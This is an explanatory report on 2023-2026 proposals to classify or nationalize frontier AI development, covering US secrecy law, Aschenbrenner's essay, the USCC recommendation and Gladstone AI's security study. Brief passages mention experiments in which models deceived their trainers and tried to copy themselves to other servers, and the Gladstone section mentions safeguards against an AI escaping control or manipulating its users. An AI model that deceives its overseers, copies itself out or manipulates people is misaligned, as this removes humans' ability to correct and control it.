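# Calls to classify or nationalize frontier AI, 2023 to 2026

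## What state secrecy for AI means, and who has called for it

A few companies, most of them American, build the world's most capable AI models and largely decide what to publish, sell or hold back. Since 2023, commentators, think tanks, advisory bodies and former insiders have argued that the state should make some of these decisions. Some want governments to keep the models, or the research behind them, secret, much as the United States did with the atomic bomb. Some want governments to own or run the companies, and several want both secrecy and state control.

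State secrecy here means any arrangement in which a government, not the developer, decides who may know something. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* discusses Anthropic's 2026 decision to keep its Mythos model from the general public and give it only to selected technology companies and organizations responsible for critical software. That was not state secrecy, because Anthropic chose the recipients. The same restriction would have come close to state secrecy if a government agency had drawn up the list.

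### Weights and insights

The argument concerns frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organization RAND on preventing the theft of model weights, uses almost the same definition. A government might want to keep two quite different things about such a model secret.

One thing a state could keep secret is a model's weights, the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the file containing the weights can, with enough chips, run the model without having paid to train it. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, known as open weights, and nobody can recall the file after that. Others keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send requests to the model.

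The other is algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how for building better models with the same computing power. One example is a change to the training procedure that halves the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance. Insights are much harder to locate. According to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, published in July 2026, they exist in code, documents, messages, devices and people's heads, and some of them fit into a few lines of code or a brief conversation. A visitor could learn one by seeing it on a screen. A company can gather its weights onto a few well-guarded servers, but as RAND points out, it cannot do that with what its staff know.

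RAND still thinks the problem is tractable. Its lower levels of protection mostly extend what well-run companies already do, such as sharing sensitive work only with staff who need it. The higher levels require isolated computer systems and buildings, closer vetting of employees, and substantial limits on how researchers normally work. Protecting insights therefore requires rules on what scientists say to one another and what they publish, whereas protecting weights is mainly a matter of guarding computers. A rival that steals weights gets one model, which will become outdated, but stolen insights help it build the next one if it has the chips.

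### How the United States keeps secrets

A government classifies information by legally marking it as secret, which limits access to people the government has vetted. The rules for most American secrets come from presidential orders, and the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) set them out in detail. An authorized official marks information Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, depending on whether the official expects a leak to cause damage, serious damage or exceptionally grave damage to national security. The official must be able to describe that damage. The information must also fall into one of eight categories, including cryptology and scientific or technological matters relating to national security. The order bars officials from classifying information to restrain competition, and from classifying basic research with no clear link to national security.

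The order also covers only information that the US government owns, controls or produces, or that someone produces for it. This probably matters more for AI than all the other conditions, because it excludes a training technique that a company's researchers develop with the company's own money. An official could classify the technique only if the company were doing the work for the government, or if the government had gained control of it in some other way.

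People who work with classified information need a security clearance, which is permission to see it. The Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023) explains that nobody can apply for one independently. A federal agency has to sponsor the person, order a background investigation and judge whether he or she is trustworthy. To read a particular document, someone with a clearance must also show a "need to know" its contents for the job. Clearances generally go to US citizens only. An agency can give a foreigner with special expertise limited access for compelling reasons, provided that investigators can examine the person's previous ten years. AI companies recruit researchers from all over the world, so the citizenship rule would affect them more than it affects a typical defense contractor.

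Some of the most sensitive material, including anything that reveals intelligence sources and methods, is also labeled "sensitive compartmented information". *ICD 705*, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), requires intelligence agencies to keep and discuss all such information in an accredited sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF). NIST's *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility (SCIF)*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, officially defines a SCIF as a room, group of rooms or building that the government has certified as meeting the Director's standards. In practice, it is a sealed and guarded space. People who propose that AI researchers work in SCIFs have this daily routine in mind.

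### Information that is secret from birth

Information about nuclear weapons falls under a different and much stricter rule, which advocates of classifying AI research tend to invoke. In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress created a category called Restricted Data. It now covers all data about designing, making or using atomic weapons, producing the nuclear material that goes into them, or using that material to generate energy. Quist's *Security Classification of Information* explains two unusual features of the category. Information that fits the definition is secret from the moment it exists, without any official having to classify it, and the government's only power is to release it. The rule also applies no matter who produced the information, so a private citizen without a clearance could work out a piece of Restricted Data and have no right to possess it. Restricted Data is therefore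 nicknamed "born secret" or "born classified".

Senator Brien McMahon's first draft of the law would have left basic nuclear science free and restricted only the related technical information. Legislators could not find a workable line between the two, and the final act controlled both. A successor act in 1954 kept the rule but made it easier to declassify information and share it with industry.

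The rule is also less automatic than its nickname suggests. Under Department of Energy regulations in force since 1998, privately produced information counts as Restricted Data only if the Secretary or Deputy Secretary personally decides so in writing. The first such decision, in June 2001, concerned a method of separating isotopes with lasers. Before that, the government usually asked people to withhold information or stop their research voluntarily. In 1950 *Scientific American* cut several sentences from an article on the hydrogen bomb at the request of the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency then in charge, and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the 1960s four companies gave up private research on enriching uranium with gas centrifuges, also at the commission's request.

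In February 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine, sent the Department of Energy a draft by the freelance writer Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works, and asked officials to check its accuracy. Morland had no security clearance and had put the piece together from public sources and interviews. Officials replied that much of it was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine refused, and announced on March 7 that it would publish. The government sued the next day, and the case, *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), came before Judge Warren in a federal court in Wisconsin.

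The magazine argued that any diligent reader could find the same facts. The government answered that the article was dangerous because it brought together ideas that nobody had published together before. Warren sided with the government. After studying sworn statements from experts on both sides, he concluded that the article contained concepts vital to the bomb that were not public, so the case can't be described simply as a ban on public facts. He doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and a corps of skilled scientists, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid some unproductive lines of research. He seems to have been swayed most by the fact that a thermonuclear war, unlike a wrongful ban on publication, could not be put right later. On March 26 he barred publication, and remarked that to his knowledge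 no American court had issued such an order before.

The government abandoned the case after other publications printed the information, and *The Progressive* ran the article that November, according to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*. No higher court ruled on the born-secret rule. By Quist's account, the case remains the only one in which the government has taken a private party to court over Restricted Data for refusing to comply.

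### Could a model be born secret?

The Act may already cover some AI models because of the nuclear information they can produce. In *AI "Born Secret"?*, Zhang and Henderson consider a model that can explain how to build a nuclear weapon by piecing together scattered public texts, much as Morland did. They think there is a high chance that a court would treat its answers as Restricted Data. If the developer keeps the weights and can filter the model's answers, perhaps only the answers are secret. If the developer publishes the weights and users can extract the nuclear information from them, some or all of the weights might have been born secret during training.

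The Act punishes disclosure only by someone who intends to harm the United States or has reason to believe that harm will follow. Zhang and Henderson doubt that this requirement would protect AI companies, because Warren more or less inferred the magazine's "reason to believe" from the danger of the material, and because companies such as Anthropic have publicly warned that their models may soon pose nuclear risks. They want the government to tell developers when a model raises concerns under the Act and how to test for them. They also wonder whether restricting information still makes sense once ordinary people have models that can reconstruct nuclear secrets.

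All of this concerns nuclear secrets inside an AI model. The Act does not cover a better way of training models, because that is not data about atomic weapons. Congress would have to pass a new law to put AI research itself under a similar rule. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, examine what such a law might look like and expect it to meet a serious free speech challenge under the First Amendment. In their outline, government agencies could classify kinds of AI research even when private researchers had done the work. Like the nuclear rule, this would reach private work, but secrecy would be less automatic because an agency would first have to classify that kind of research.

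### Who owns the developer, and who may know the work

Nationalization and secrecy are separate policies, though people who talk about a "Manhattan Project for AI" often conflate them. Nationalization means government ownership or command of AI developers, while secrecy limits who may know about their work. A government can impose secrecy without nationalizing. The secrecy rules of the original Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the atomic bomb, bound many people who remained employees of private corporations and universities. Defense companies have operated in much the same way ever since, with private shareholders and classified products. Governments can also fund research without keeping it secret, as European governments jointly do at the physics laboratory CERN, which publishes its results.

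The Cairo Review makes a related complaint that the word "nationalization" hides the practical questions of who holds a model, who may use it and who approves its release. A government can take over many of these decisions one at a time, through reporting rules, contracts and access agreements, without buying any shares. This is usually called soft nationalization.

The proposals differ on both questions. In 2023 the investor Ian Hogarth and the former AI executive Charles Jennings called for public control of the most advanced work, as did the paper "Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)". The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 for a secured government project. Later that year the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a crash program to reach human-level AI, and in 2025 the consultancy Gladstone AI studied how a national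 project might work. In 2026, according to The Cairo Review, a draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn mentioned "potential nationalization" in connection with superintelligence (AI much more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work), and President Trump expressed interest in public equity stakes in leading AI companies.

| | Developers stay private | Government owns, commands or takes a stake in developers |
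|---|---|---|
| **Secrecy or sealed facilities are central** | Mark and Scher | Hogarth; MAGIC; Aschenbrenner; Gladstone AI |
| **Secrecy is secondary or unspecified** | US-China commission | Jennings; Blackburn draft; Trump |

Some of these placements are rough. Aschenbrenner, for instance, expected private companies to take part in a government-directed project. The placement of Mark and Scher is also rough, since they call research classification sound policy but do not argue that it should come first.

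| Date | Author | What would become secret | Who would own or run the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Ian Hogarth | Work on the most powerful AI, inside a sealed facility | Governments |
| August 2023 | Charles Jennings | Secondary to public control | US government |
| October 2023 | MAGIC proposal | Advanced AI development, inside one secure institution | Member states jointly |
| June 2024 | Leopold Aschenbrenner | Weights and algorithmic insights | Government-led project with private partners |
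| November 2024 | US-China commission | Not specified | Private companies under government contracts |
| April 2025 | Gladstone AI | Weights and research of a national superintelligence project | Government-backed project |
| September 2025 | Mark and Scher | Research that an agency classifies | Private developers |
| By mid-2026 | Blackburn draft bill | Not specified | Possibly the government, as a contingency |
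| June 2026 | President Trump | Nothing | Private owners, with a public stake |

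## Aschenbrenner's case for a secured government project

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay on where AI was heading and how the US government would respond. He had worked until that spring on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI systems smarter than themselves. According to the blog post *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), he says OpenAI fired him after he sent its board a memo about security.

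Aschenbrenner forecasts artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the intellectual work of a skilled professional, by about 2027. He expects such systems to then take over AI research and speed it up so much that they produce superintelligence by about 2030, a process he calls an intelligence explosion. He believes a lead of a few months could then decide a war. His case for secrecy depends on this forecast, because the weapon would consist of a computer file and some know-how, which a rival could steal.

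### What a spy could take

Aschenbrenner described the leading AI companies as easy targets. Thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, he wrote, with almost no background checks, and researchers gossiped about their work at San Francisco parties. Much of this is one insider's impression, but he also gave two checkable examples. In early 2024 the US Attorney General announced the arrest of a Chinese national who had taken AI code from Google. According to the indictment, the man pasted the code into Apple Notes, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to his own account. The second example was Google DeepMind, in his view perhaps the best defended of the labs, which had published a scale of security levels from 0 to 4 and admitted to being at 0. By his reading, a company would need level 3 to keep out a country like North Korea, and level 4 to have a chance against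 the most capable states.

Aschenbrenner expected espionage to get much worse. He doubted that the Chinese government had grasped what AGI would mean, and thought that once it did, it would put billions of dollars and thousands of people into infiltrating American labs. To show what intelligence agencies can already do, he cited known operations such as breaking into any iPhone with only a phone number, infiltrating an atomic weapons program whose computers had no outside connection, and stealing 22 million security clearance files from the US government.

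Aschenbrenner most feared the theft of the weights of a model that could do AI research by itself. A country far behind could put copies of the model to work, start its own intelligence explosion and wipe out the American lead. In 2024, though, he saw little harm in losing the weights of GPT-4, then OpenAI's main model.

Aschenbrenner considered protecting insights more urgent than protecting weights, because he believed the labs were already discovering the techniques that would lead to AGI. The labs were running out of internet text to train on, a limit he called the data wall. He expected them to get past it by training on text written by other models and by using reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. In his view, a country without these methods could not get past the data wall, however many chips it had. He therefore wanted the strictest protection for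 insights years before weights would need it. He also wanted work on protecting weights to start immediately, but only because redesigning hardware and data centers takes years.

Aschenbrenner estimated that better techniques reduce the computing power needed for a given result by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly a factor of three. At that rate, a two-year lead in technique is worth ten times the computing power, and a four-year lead a hundred times. He expected American labs to be years ahead if they could keep their secrets, so he concluded that secrecy could easily be worth 10 to 100 times the computing power. US export controls on chips, by comparison, raised Chinese labs' computing costs perhaps threefold. His estimate of the value of secrecy holds only if Chinese researchers do not find the same techniques themselves in the meantime.

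### Why he thinks companies need the state

Aschenbrenner thought that private firms could stop ordinary commercial spying. Trading firms such as Jane Street keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation. He guessed that only dozens of people at a lab need the details of any one breakthrough, so the lab could vet and watch them closely.

He thought a determined state would get past all of this. Russian hackers had recently stolen emails from Microsoft's executives. A security expert he does not name estimated that China could probably still steal the weights after a private crash program if it made the theft its top priority, and that only something like a government project would bring the chance below ten percent. A government can vet employees far more intrusively than a company can, threaten leakers with prison, and draw on the National Security Agency (NSA),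 the US agency for electronic spying and code-breaking.

This part of Aschenbrenner's case is less well supported than the rest. It relies heavily on one anonymous estimate, and the 22 million clearance files on his list were stolen from the government he wants to put in charge. He concedes that the government's record is imperfect but argues that nobody else has the powers or the experience.

He declined to give a full specification, and referred readers to RAND's report on weights for that. But he named these measures:

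- "air-gapped" data centers, which have no connection to outside networks, with physical security like that of the most secure military bases
- the same protection for data centers that run finished models as for those that train them
- new forms of hardware encryption, and close checks on the whole hardware supply chain
- all research staff working in SCIFs
- security clearances, regular integrity tests, constant monitoring and much less freedom to leave
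- rigid separation of information between teams
- sign-off by several people before anyone runs code
- strict limits on the use of outside software and services
- continual attempts by the NSA, or a similar body, to break in

Under these rules the government would decide who may work on frontier AI, because nobody could do the research without a clearance. The rule that data centers running finished models have no outside connection might hurt the companies even more. Taken literally, it would end the ordinary sale of any model it covered, because those data centers could not answer customers' requests over the internet. Aschenbrenner expected companies to turn to civilian products once the most dangerous period had passed, much as Boeing built bombers for the military and then used the technology in its 707 airliner.

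### The cost in speed

Aschenbrenner accepts that tighter security would slow American research but argues that it would preserve the country's lead. A precaution that slows one lab by 10 percent hurts it against its rivals, so each lab has a reason to skip it. If every lab accepts the same delay, none loses ground to the others, and the country keeps its lead while moving at 90 percent of its former speed. Without that security, he says, the labs would move at full speed but the country would have no lead, because China would steal everything immediately. He adds that Washington will eventually demand tight security anyway, and that imposing it suddenly on the eve of superintelligence would disrupt research far more than phasing it in.

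His comparison is too stark. He offers the 10 percent as an illustration and does not measure it, and moving every researcher into a SCIF and keeping teams from talking to each other would probably slow research by more than that. RAND also expects its higher levels of protection to limit normal research substantially. A country with leaky labs would still have some lead, since a thief gets only some of the insights, gets them late, and still has to make them work. But his point about competition still holds, and it is a good reason for the government to set common security rules, which it could do without owning or running any of the companies.

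Aschenbrenner disagrees with people who accept that secrets will leak but expect the United States to stay ahead anyway. He argues that China may be able to build power plants and data centers faster, and may take fewer precautions. Even a narrow American win would worry him, because with a lead of only one or two months, the United States could not stop for six months to fix a safety problem, as it could with a lead of one or two years.

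Aschenbrenner's main historical example comes from Richard Rhodes's book *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi measured how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons, and the result suggested that graphite would work in a chain reaction. His colleague Leo Szilard pressed him not to publish, and Fermi angrily objected but eventually agreed. Early in 1941 Walther Bothe made the same measurement in Heidelberg, got it wrong, and had no published result to check it against. The German project turned to heavy water instead, a mistake that Aschenbrenner thinks doomed it. If he is right, withholding Fermi's result mattered a great deal. But Fermi withheld it because a colleague persuaded him to, so the story is better evidence for secrecy than for state control of it.

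### The project he expects

In the chapter *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicts that the government will take charge of AGI development. He compares this to the spring of 2020, when American officials played down Covid for weeks, then shut down the country and spent trillions of dollars. He expects leading scientists, executives and officials to gradually agree that AGI is close. This might happen faster after a frightening demonstration, such as a model helping a novice make a bioweapon, or after the discovery of Chinese spies in the labs. In his forecast, the mood in Washington turns somber around 2026 or 2027. The project is underway at some point between late 2026 and 2028, and a core team of a few hundred researchers moves to a secure site.

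Aschenbrenner expects the government to work with the AI labs much as the Pentagon works with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The labs, the big cloud companies and the government would form a joint venture, perhaps through defense contracts, and the labs would "voluntarily" merge (the quotation marks are his). Shareholders might keep their shares, though the government would direct the most important work. He points out that this would give private companies an unusually large role in developing a weapon of mass destruction, since companies that make parts for nuclear weapons may never possess a complete one. He does not rule out literal nationalization, with researchers employed by the military, but he does not think it necessary.

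Congress would pay for the chips and power. Aschenbrenner suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials, because he wants to avoid the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, which Congress and even the vice president knew nothing about. He also hopes for a coalition with Britain, Japan, South Korea and the NATO democracies. His precedent is the Quebec Agreement, the secret wartime pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt agreed to pool their countries' work on the atomic bomb. Other countries would receive the peaceful benefits of superintelligence if they agreed not to build their own.

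Aschenbrenner says security alone would make the project necessary, but he also gives other reasons. He does not want a chief executive to command what amounts to a military force, and he trusts courts, Congress and the armed forces to restrain a president more than he trusts a company's board to restrain its boss. He also thinks competing labs would race through the intelligence explosion, whereas a single project could give up some of its lead to work on safety.

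Aschenbrenner says his main claim is "not normative, but descriptive", meaning that the project will happen whether or not anyone likes it. Yet in the same chapter he calls it the only sane option. These claims need different evidence. His advice might be good even if the government never starts the project, and the government could build exactly what he describes and regret it. He links the two claims by arguing that if the government is going to step in anyway, it should do so a couple of years early, while there is still time to secure the labs and prepare officials. He admits that he is not confident a government project would be competent.

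### Replies to the essay

At the time, many people doubted that AGI was so close. *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (Axios, 2024) reported that most experts did not expect AGI to develop from existing language models. It also noted that Aschenbrenner had founded an investment firm focused on AGI, so he had a financial interest in the subject.

Kannegieter (2024) gave the fullest early rebuttal in *AI Timelines and National Security*, published by the law and security site Lawfare. He argued that expecting AGI by 2027 meant taking on faith that models could really reason, that developers would find enough good data, and that they would stop models from making things up. His evidence included a set of abstract puzzles on which the best AI system scored 43 percent and people averaged 84 percent. Later progress has weakened this evidence. Within months of the essay, OpenAI released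 o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, a leading model scored 60 percent when Aschenbrenner was writing, and by May 2026 the best score listed in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* was 94 percent.

Kannegieter's warning about policy has held up better. He wrote that if leaders believe a contest for national survival will end within three years, they can justify almost anything, including nationalizing labs and shutting out foreign researchers. An extra decade would leave time for safety research and for building trust between governments. Aschenbrenner's timeline looks more plausible now than it did in 2024, but a government that acted on the wrong date would still have done the damage before it discovered the error.

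Another critic, writing on an online forum in July 2024, accepted Aschenbrenner's forecasts about AI but denied that a Manhattan Project follows from them. Modern armies depend on electricity, steel and computing, and governments buy all three from private industry. A stealth bomber's secrets lie in the last few steps of making it, so the government guards those steps but not general inputs such as electricity. If AI is also a general input, and becomes a weapon only when combined with special tools and secret information, then the government can guard that combination and keep buying the rest from private companies.

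This seems the better account of how the US government has behaved so far, but it has a gap as an argument about what the government ought to do. The critic accepted that a model could become able to do all intellectual work. A rival that stole such a model could have it design the remaining steps, whereas a rival that stole the design of a power station would still have to build the bomber. The argument therefore depends heavily on how much a general model can do without special tools, and models need less help each year.

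*Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later critique, points out that governments could control nuclear weapons because bombs need uranium or plutonium, which are scarce and hard to make, while nothing comparable limits the spread of a training technique. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model comparable to o1. It had relied on published research and reverse engineering, which a SCIF would not have prevented. The same post questions whether a government project would be safe. Aschenbrenner was optimistic that researchers could keep superhuman AI under control, but in later experiments models deceived their trainers and tried to copy themselves to other servers. If control is as hard as those results suggest, a secret project racing against China could be a dangerous place to attempt it.

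### How the forecasts stand in December 2026

| Forecast of June 2024 | When due | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| American labs leak key AGI breakthroughs to China | By mid-2026 | No public proof |
| Washington considers an AI Manhattan Project | 2026 or 2027 | Partly borne out, mostly in rhetoric |
| Leading labs merge into a national effort | Late 2026 to 2028 | No merger |
| Core researchers move to a secure site | Late 2026 to 2028 | No sign of it |
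| Congress appropriates trillions | No separate date | Had not happened by May 2026 |
| Democracies form a coalition to build AGI | No separate date | Had not formed by May 2026 |
| Superintelligence | By 2030 | Not yet due |

The predicted leak is the only item whose deadline has clearly passed, and it is the hardest to judge because successful spying leaves little trace. The forum post *How did Leopold do?*, whose analysis came mostly from Anthropic's model Claude, found in March 2026 that security at the labs was still about as inadequate as Aschenbrenner had said. One reader replied that China had not mounted a state cyberattack to steal weights or insights. Another thought it was too early to expect evidence either way. Chinese labs have advanced, but the known examples, such as R1, owe more to published work than to theft.

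Aschenbrenner also expected open models to fall a couple of years behind the best private ones, because the leading labs had stopped publishing their methods. His estimate of the value of secrecy assumed a lead of years. Edison (2026), in *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard*, a partly AI-written review, calls the prediction about open models Aschenbrenner's clearest miss, and elsewhere puts the leading open Chinese models about three to six months behind.

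Aschenbrenner's political forecasts have been the least accurate. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which put the Department of Energy's national laboratories to work on AI for science, and his order invoked the Manhattan Project. But the AI companies stayed separate and competitive, and private investors paid for most of the new data centers. The government also relaxed its chip export controls in January 2026, when it began to review applications to sell certain advanced chips to China case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. A government preparing for the contest Aschenbrenner describes would more likely have tightened those rules.

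The companies have since moved further into ordinary commerce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, noted that Anthropic was going public on November 19. That same week Stan (2026), in *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI 'national champions'*, reported that the administration planned to name more than two dozen AI companies national champions to help them sell abroad. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*, reported that Trump had raised the idea of a government "partnership" with AI companies in June, but this meant partial public ownership and did not involve secrecy.

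Defense work is the closest match so far to what Aschenbrenner predicted. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, and Claude became the first AI model authorized for use on classified networks. But a company can sell to the military without handing over control of its research, and he predicted that the labs would merge and their researchers would move to a guarded site by the end of 2028.

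He has brought his date for superintelligence forward. Dina (2026) reports in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'* that he gave the 2028 date in a letter to his hedge fund's investors, dated November 24, 2026. In the letter, he also bets on Anthropic, one of the private companies that his proposed government project would absorb.

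## Plans from Washington advisers: the US-China commission and Gladstone AI

Five months after Aschenbrenner published his essay, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) recommended a Manhattan Project for AI. Congress created the commission in 2000 to study how trade with China affects national security. All 12 commissioners approved the USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). They chose ten of its 32 recommendations as the most important and listed the AI project first.

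### What the commission asked for

In its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024), the USCC called on Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" that would be "dedicated to racing to and acquiring an Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) capability". It defined AGI as systems that at least match humans in every kind of thinking and "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". (The USCC's *Recommendations* web page has "usurp" instead of "surpass".) The second half of this definition sets a much higher bar than Aschenbrenner's, which required only that AGI do the work of a skilled professional. A machine that beat the best human at everything would be close to what he called superintelligence.

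The commission recommended that Congress authorize the executive branch to sign broad multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and fund them, though it gave no sum. It also recommended that the secretary of defense give a "DX" rating to items in the "artificial intelligence ecosystem", a phrase that could cover anything from chips to cooling pumps. DX is the higher of two priority levels for defense orders, and suppliers have to fill DX-rated orders before all others. The government would have gained a good deal of power over the supply chain without owning any of it, since a manufacturer of chips or transformers might have had to make its commercial customers wait.

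The commissioners' recommendation does not mention classification, security clearances or guarded sites, and it has no provision for protecting weights. The closest they came to asking for secrecy was a separate proposal to bar China-based investors from board seats and information rights in strategic technology companies. That would limit what those investors could learn, but not what companies could disclose to others.

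Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the AI project, told Axios (2025) that it would have to run through contracts with AI companies, and that the commission had left the details to the executive branch. He said the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program had also relied on contracts with industry. The Army ran the Manhattan Project in secret and NASA ran Apollo largely in public, so his examples don't show whether the AI project would be secret. Kuiken also said he would rather the US government had this capability than the Chinese government. If he meant that literally, the US government would hold the finished system, but the commission never specified who would own it.

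A freelance journalist, writing in The Obsolete Newsletter on the day of the release, called the evidence for such a race "threadbare". Kuiken's explanation tends to support the criticism. He had told his fellow commissioners to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to rely on the intelligence agencies to warn them. That advice would justify a crash program whatever China was doing, though it may be a sensible way to handle uncertainty. Reuters noted that the commission offered no specific investment strategy. A year later, the commission was urging Congress to launch a sweeping initiative on quantum technology and AI, according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025).

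### Gladstone AI's study of a national project

The commission had not explained how to protect such a project from spies. Harris and Harris (2025) tried to work this out in *America's Superintelligence Project*. Jeremie and Edouard Harris run Gladstone AI, a small consultancy that wrote a report for the State Department in 2024. In that report, they urged the government to consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights, possibly with prison terms. Developers could still sell access to their models under such a ban.

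During a lab tour for the earlier report, a researcher took Jeremie Harris aside and asked him to recommend nationalizing frontier AI research. He considered that an extreme measure. The 2025 study leaves open whether the government should nationalize the labs, put them under contract or only offer them incentives. Harris and Harris focus on the practical problems any government-backed project would have to solve, and they want the government to start on many of the fixes even if it never launches a project.

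They spent 12 months on the study and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including special forces operators, former state hackers, constitutional lawyers, and researchers and executives at the top labs. In November 2024 they toured a data center with former special forces operators and intelligence professionals, who looked for ways to attack it. Almost all of their sources are anonymous, and the published version has long blacked-out passages, so outsiders cannot check many of the most alarming findings. Many of the sources had spent their careers breaking into guarded places, so they may have been better at spotting weaknesses than at judging how likely an attack was.

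#### Data centers and their parts

The visitors concluded that a saboteur could disable the data center, worth about $2 billion, for $20,000 to $30,000. The center's security chief guessed that repairs would take a year, or at least six months. Harris and Harris withheld the method, but thought that fixing the weakness would cost a few hundred thousand dollars.

They also think sabotage can lead to theft. If an enemy destroys the most secure data center during a race, its owner has to stop work or move the model somewhere with weaker defenses, where a spy can get at the weights. A plan that protects only the file would not prevent this. RAND's 2024 report on weights covered theft but not attacks meant to destroy the computers, so this point adds to it.

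Gladstone AI was as worried about the supply chain as about the data center buildings. Most transformer substations contain Chinese-made components that a saboteur could use as a back door. Server boards carry a chip, called a baseboard management controller, that checks temperature, voltage and the like, and keeps running when the main server is off. Whoever controls that chip has privileged access to the machine. ASPEED, a Taiwanese company, makes 70 percent of these chips.

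Taiwan also dominates the last stage of making AI processors. Harris and Harris estimate that the chipmaker TSMC's factory in Arizona could make enough silicon for about 11.5 million of Nvidia's H100 processors a year if it made nothing else. But almost all the capacity for packaging, which joins the silicon to memory and power, was in Taiwan, and the Arizona packaging plant then in preparation would not be complete until 2028. A former intelligence official told them that the only guaranteed defense was to control every component from the mine to the finished installation. No country could do that quickly, and they accept that perfect security is impossible.

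They wanted the project to meet the highest of the five security levels in RAND's report, which is meant to withstand top-priority attacks by the most capable states. A former operative of Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, told them that even people who had read the report underestimated how hard this would be. Several teams had looked into upgrading an existing data center to that level and had provisionally concluded that nobody could do it. The project would therefore need a new site, and its designers would have to work with the intelligence agencies from the start.

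One reason is that computers give off electromagnetic signals, sound and vibration, which an eavesdropper can use to work out some of what a machine is doing. Harris and Harris saw a live demonstration in which hackers reconstructed the architecture of a small AI model from its power consumption alone. They think it plausible that some states can extract weights in a similar way. Other analysts have argued that such signals carry too little information for that. The demonstration doesn't settle the matter, because a model's architecture is only the plan of how its parts connect, and a frontier model's weights contain far more information.

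#### Spies and staff

Harris and Harris are best known for their claim that all leading US labs are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party has infiltrated their staff or systems. They cite a former defense official with long counterintelligence experience who gave them the same assessment. In their earlier investigation, lab insiders told them that foreign states regularly stole the weights of leading models. Another former official described non-public cases in which unpublished Google research reached students at Chinese universities.

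Harris and Harris advise the government to assume that Beijing already knows every algorithmic secret in every American lab, mostly because the theft would be easy. Chinese intelligence plausibly has some access, given its motive and the weak defenses that the insiders describe. Security planners often have good reason to assume the worst, but doing so doesn't show how much of China's progress came from stealing. The pair themselves call Chinese labs genuine contenders "even absent espionage".

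A senior researcher told the pair that well over half of the researchers at frontier labs were born abroad and that a fairly large share were Chinese nationals. They report that Chinese intelligence pressures such researchers through relatives and property in China, starting with small punishments, such as worse healthcare for a parent, and escalating to imprisonment. They say it also targets US citizens of Chinese descent. Lab researchers told them that a single insight, passed on in ten minutes, might let a rival train a model ten times more efficiently.

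The staff of a national project would undergo detailed inquiries about family and travel, hand over their phones and laptops for review, and be monitored continuously. Harris and Harris think the ordinary clearance process is too slow and misses too much, including public information. They would replace it with faster checks, some run by private firms, and let the labs hire and fire based on the results. They would also greatly expand the limited access that US national laboratories can already give to foreign specialists.

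The pair acknowledge that the project would lose a lot of talent under these rules. They believe that many researchers would accept surveillance and a remote site because they see superintelligence as a calling. Some surely would, but the vetting might still exclude some of the best people, since a researcher whose parents live in China could fail it without having done anything wrong.

#### What the government would guard

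Under this plan, the government would secure AI research, including work on new algorithms, as well as model weights. The research would move to sites far from cities, where spies would find it harder to listen in. Intelligence agencies would help design the processors and the buildings. Harris and Harris also want the project to work with an offensive team that disrupts Chinese AI projects from the first day, because every operator they interviewed said that defense alone cannot protect something this valuable.

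They put security ahead of speed. Like Aschenbrenner, they think the United States has no real lead as long as spies can steal its discoveries, so the project would secure its own work and delay China's before trying to speed up.

### Who would give the orders

Harris and Harris worried almost as much about what would happen if the project succeeded as they did about theft. If the project built a superintelligence it could control, a handful of people would command it. They wrote that a political appointee on a four-year term might hold more power than any leader in history, and would have taken the job without expecting anything like that.

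They drew on the chain of command for nuclear weapons. Specialists told them that in some circumstances the chain begins with base commanders rather than the president, because the commanders hold delegated authority to launch, subject to further checks. Similarly, the project's cyber operators could make certain narrow decisions immediately but would pass larger ones up to people who answer to voters. Several leaders, each responsible for a different concern such as security or control of the AI, would have to approve in advance any training run likely to produce a dangerous capability. The project would also need the power to halt development after a serious breach.

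Some of their proposals respond to complaints they heard from lab researchers and officials that company policy teams filter what the government hears. The project's overseers would talk to technical staff directly, and whistleblowers would have legal protection. A full-time official would watch for signs that the AI was escaping control. Nobody could use a sufficiently persuasive model alone, in case it manipulated them.

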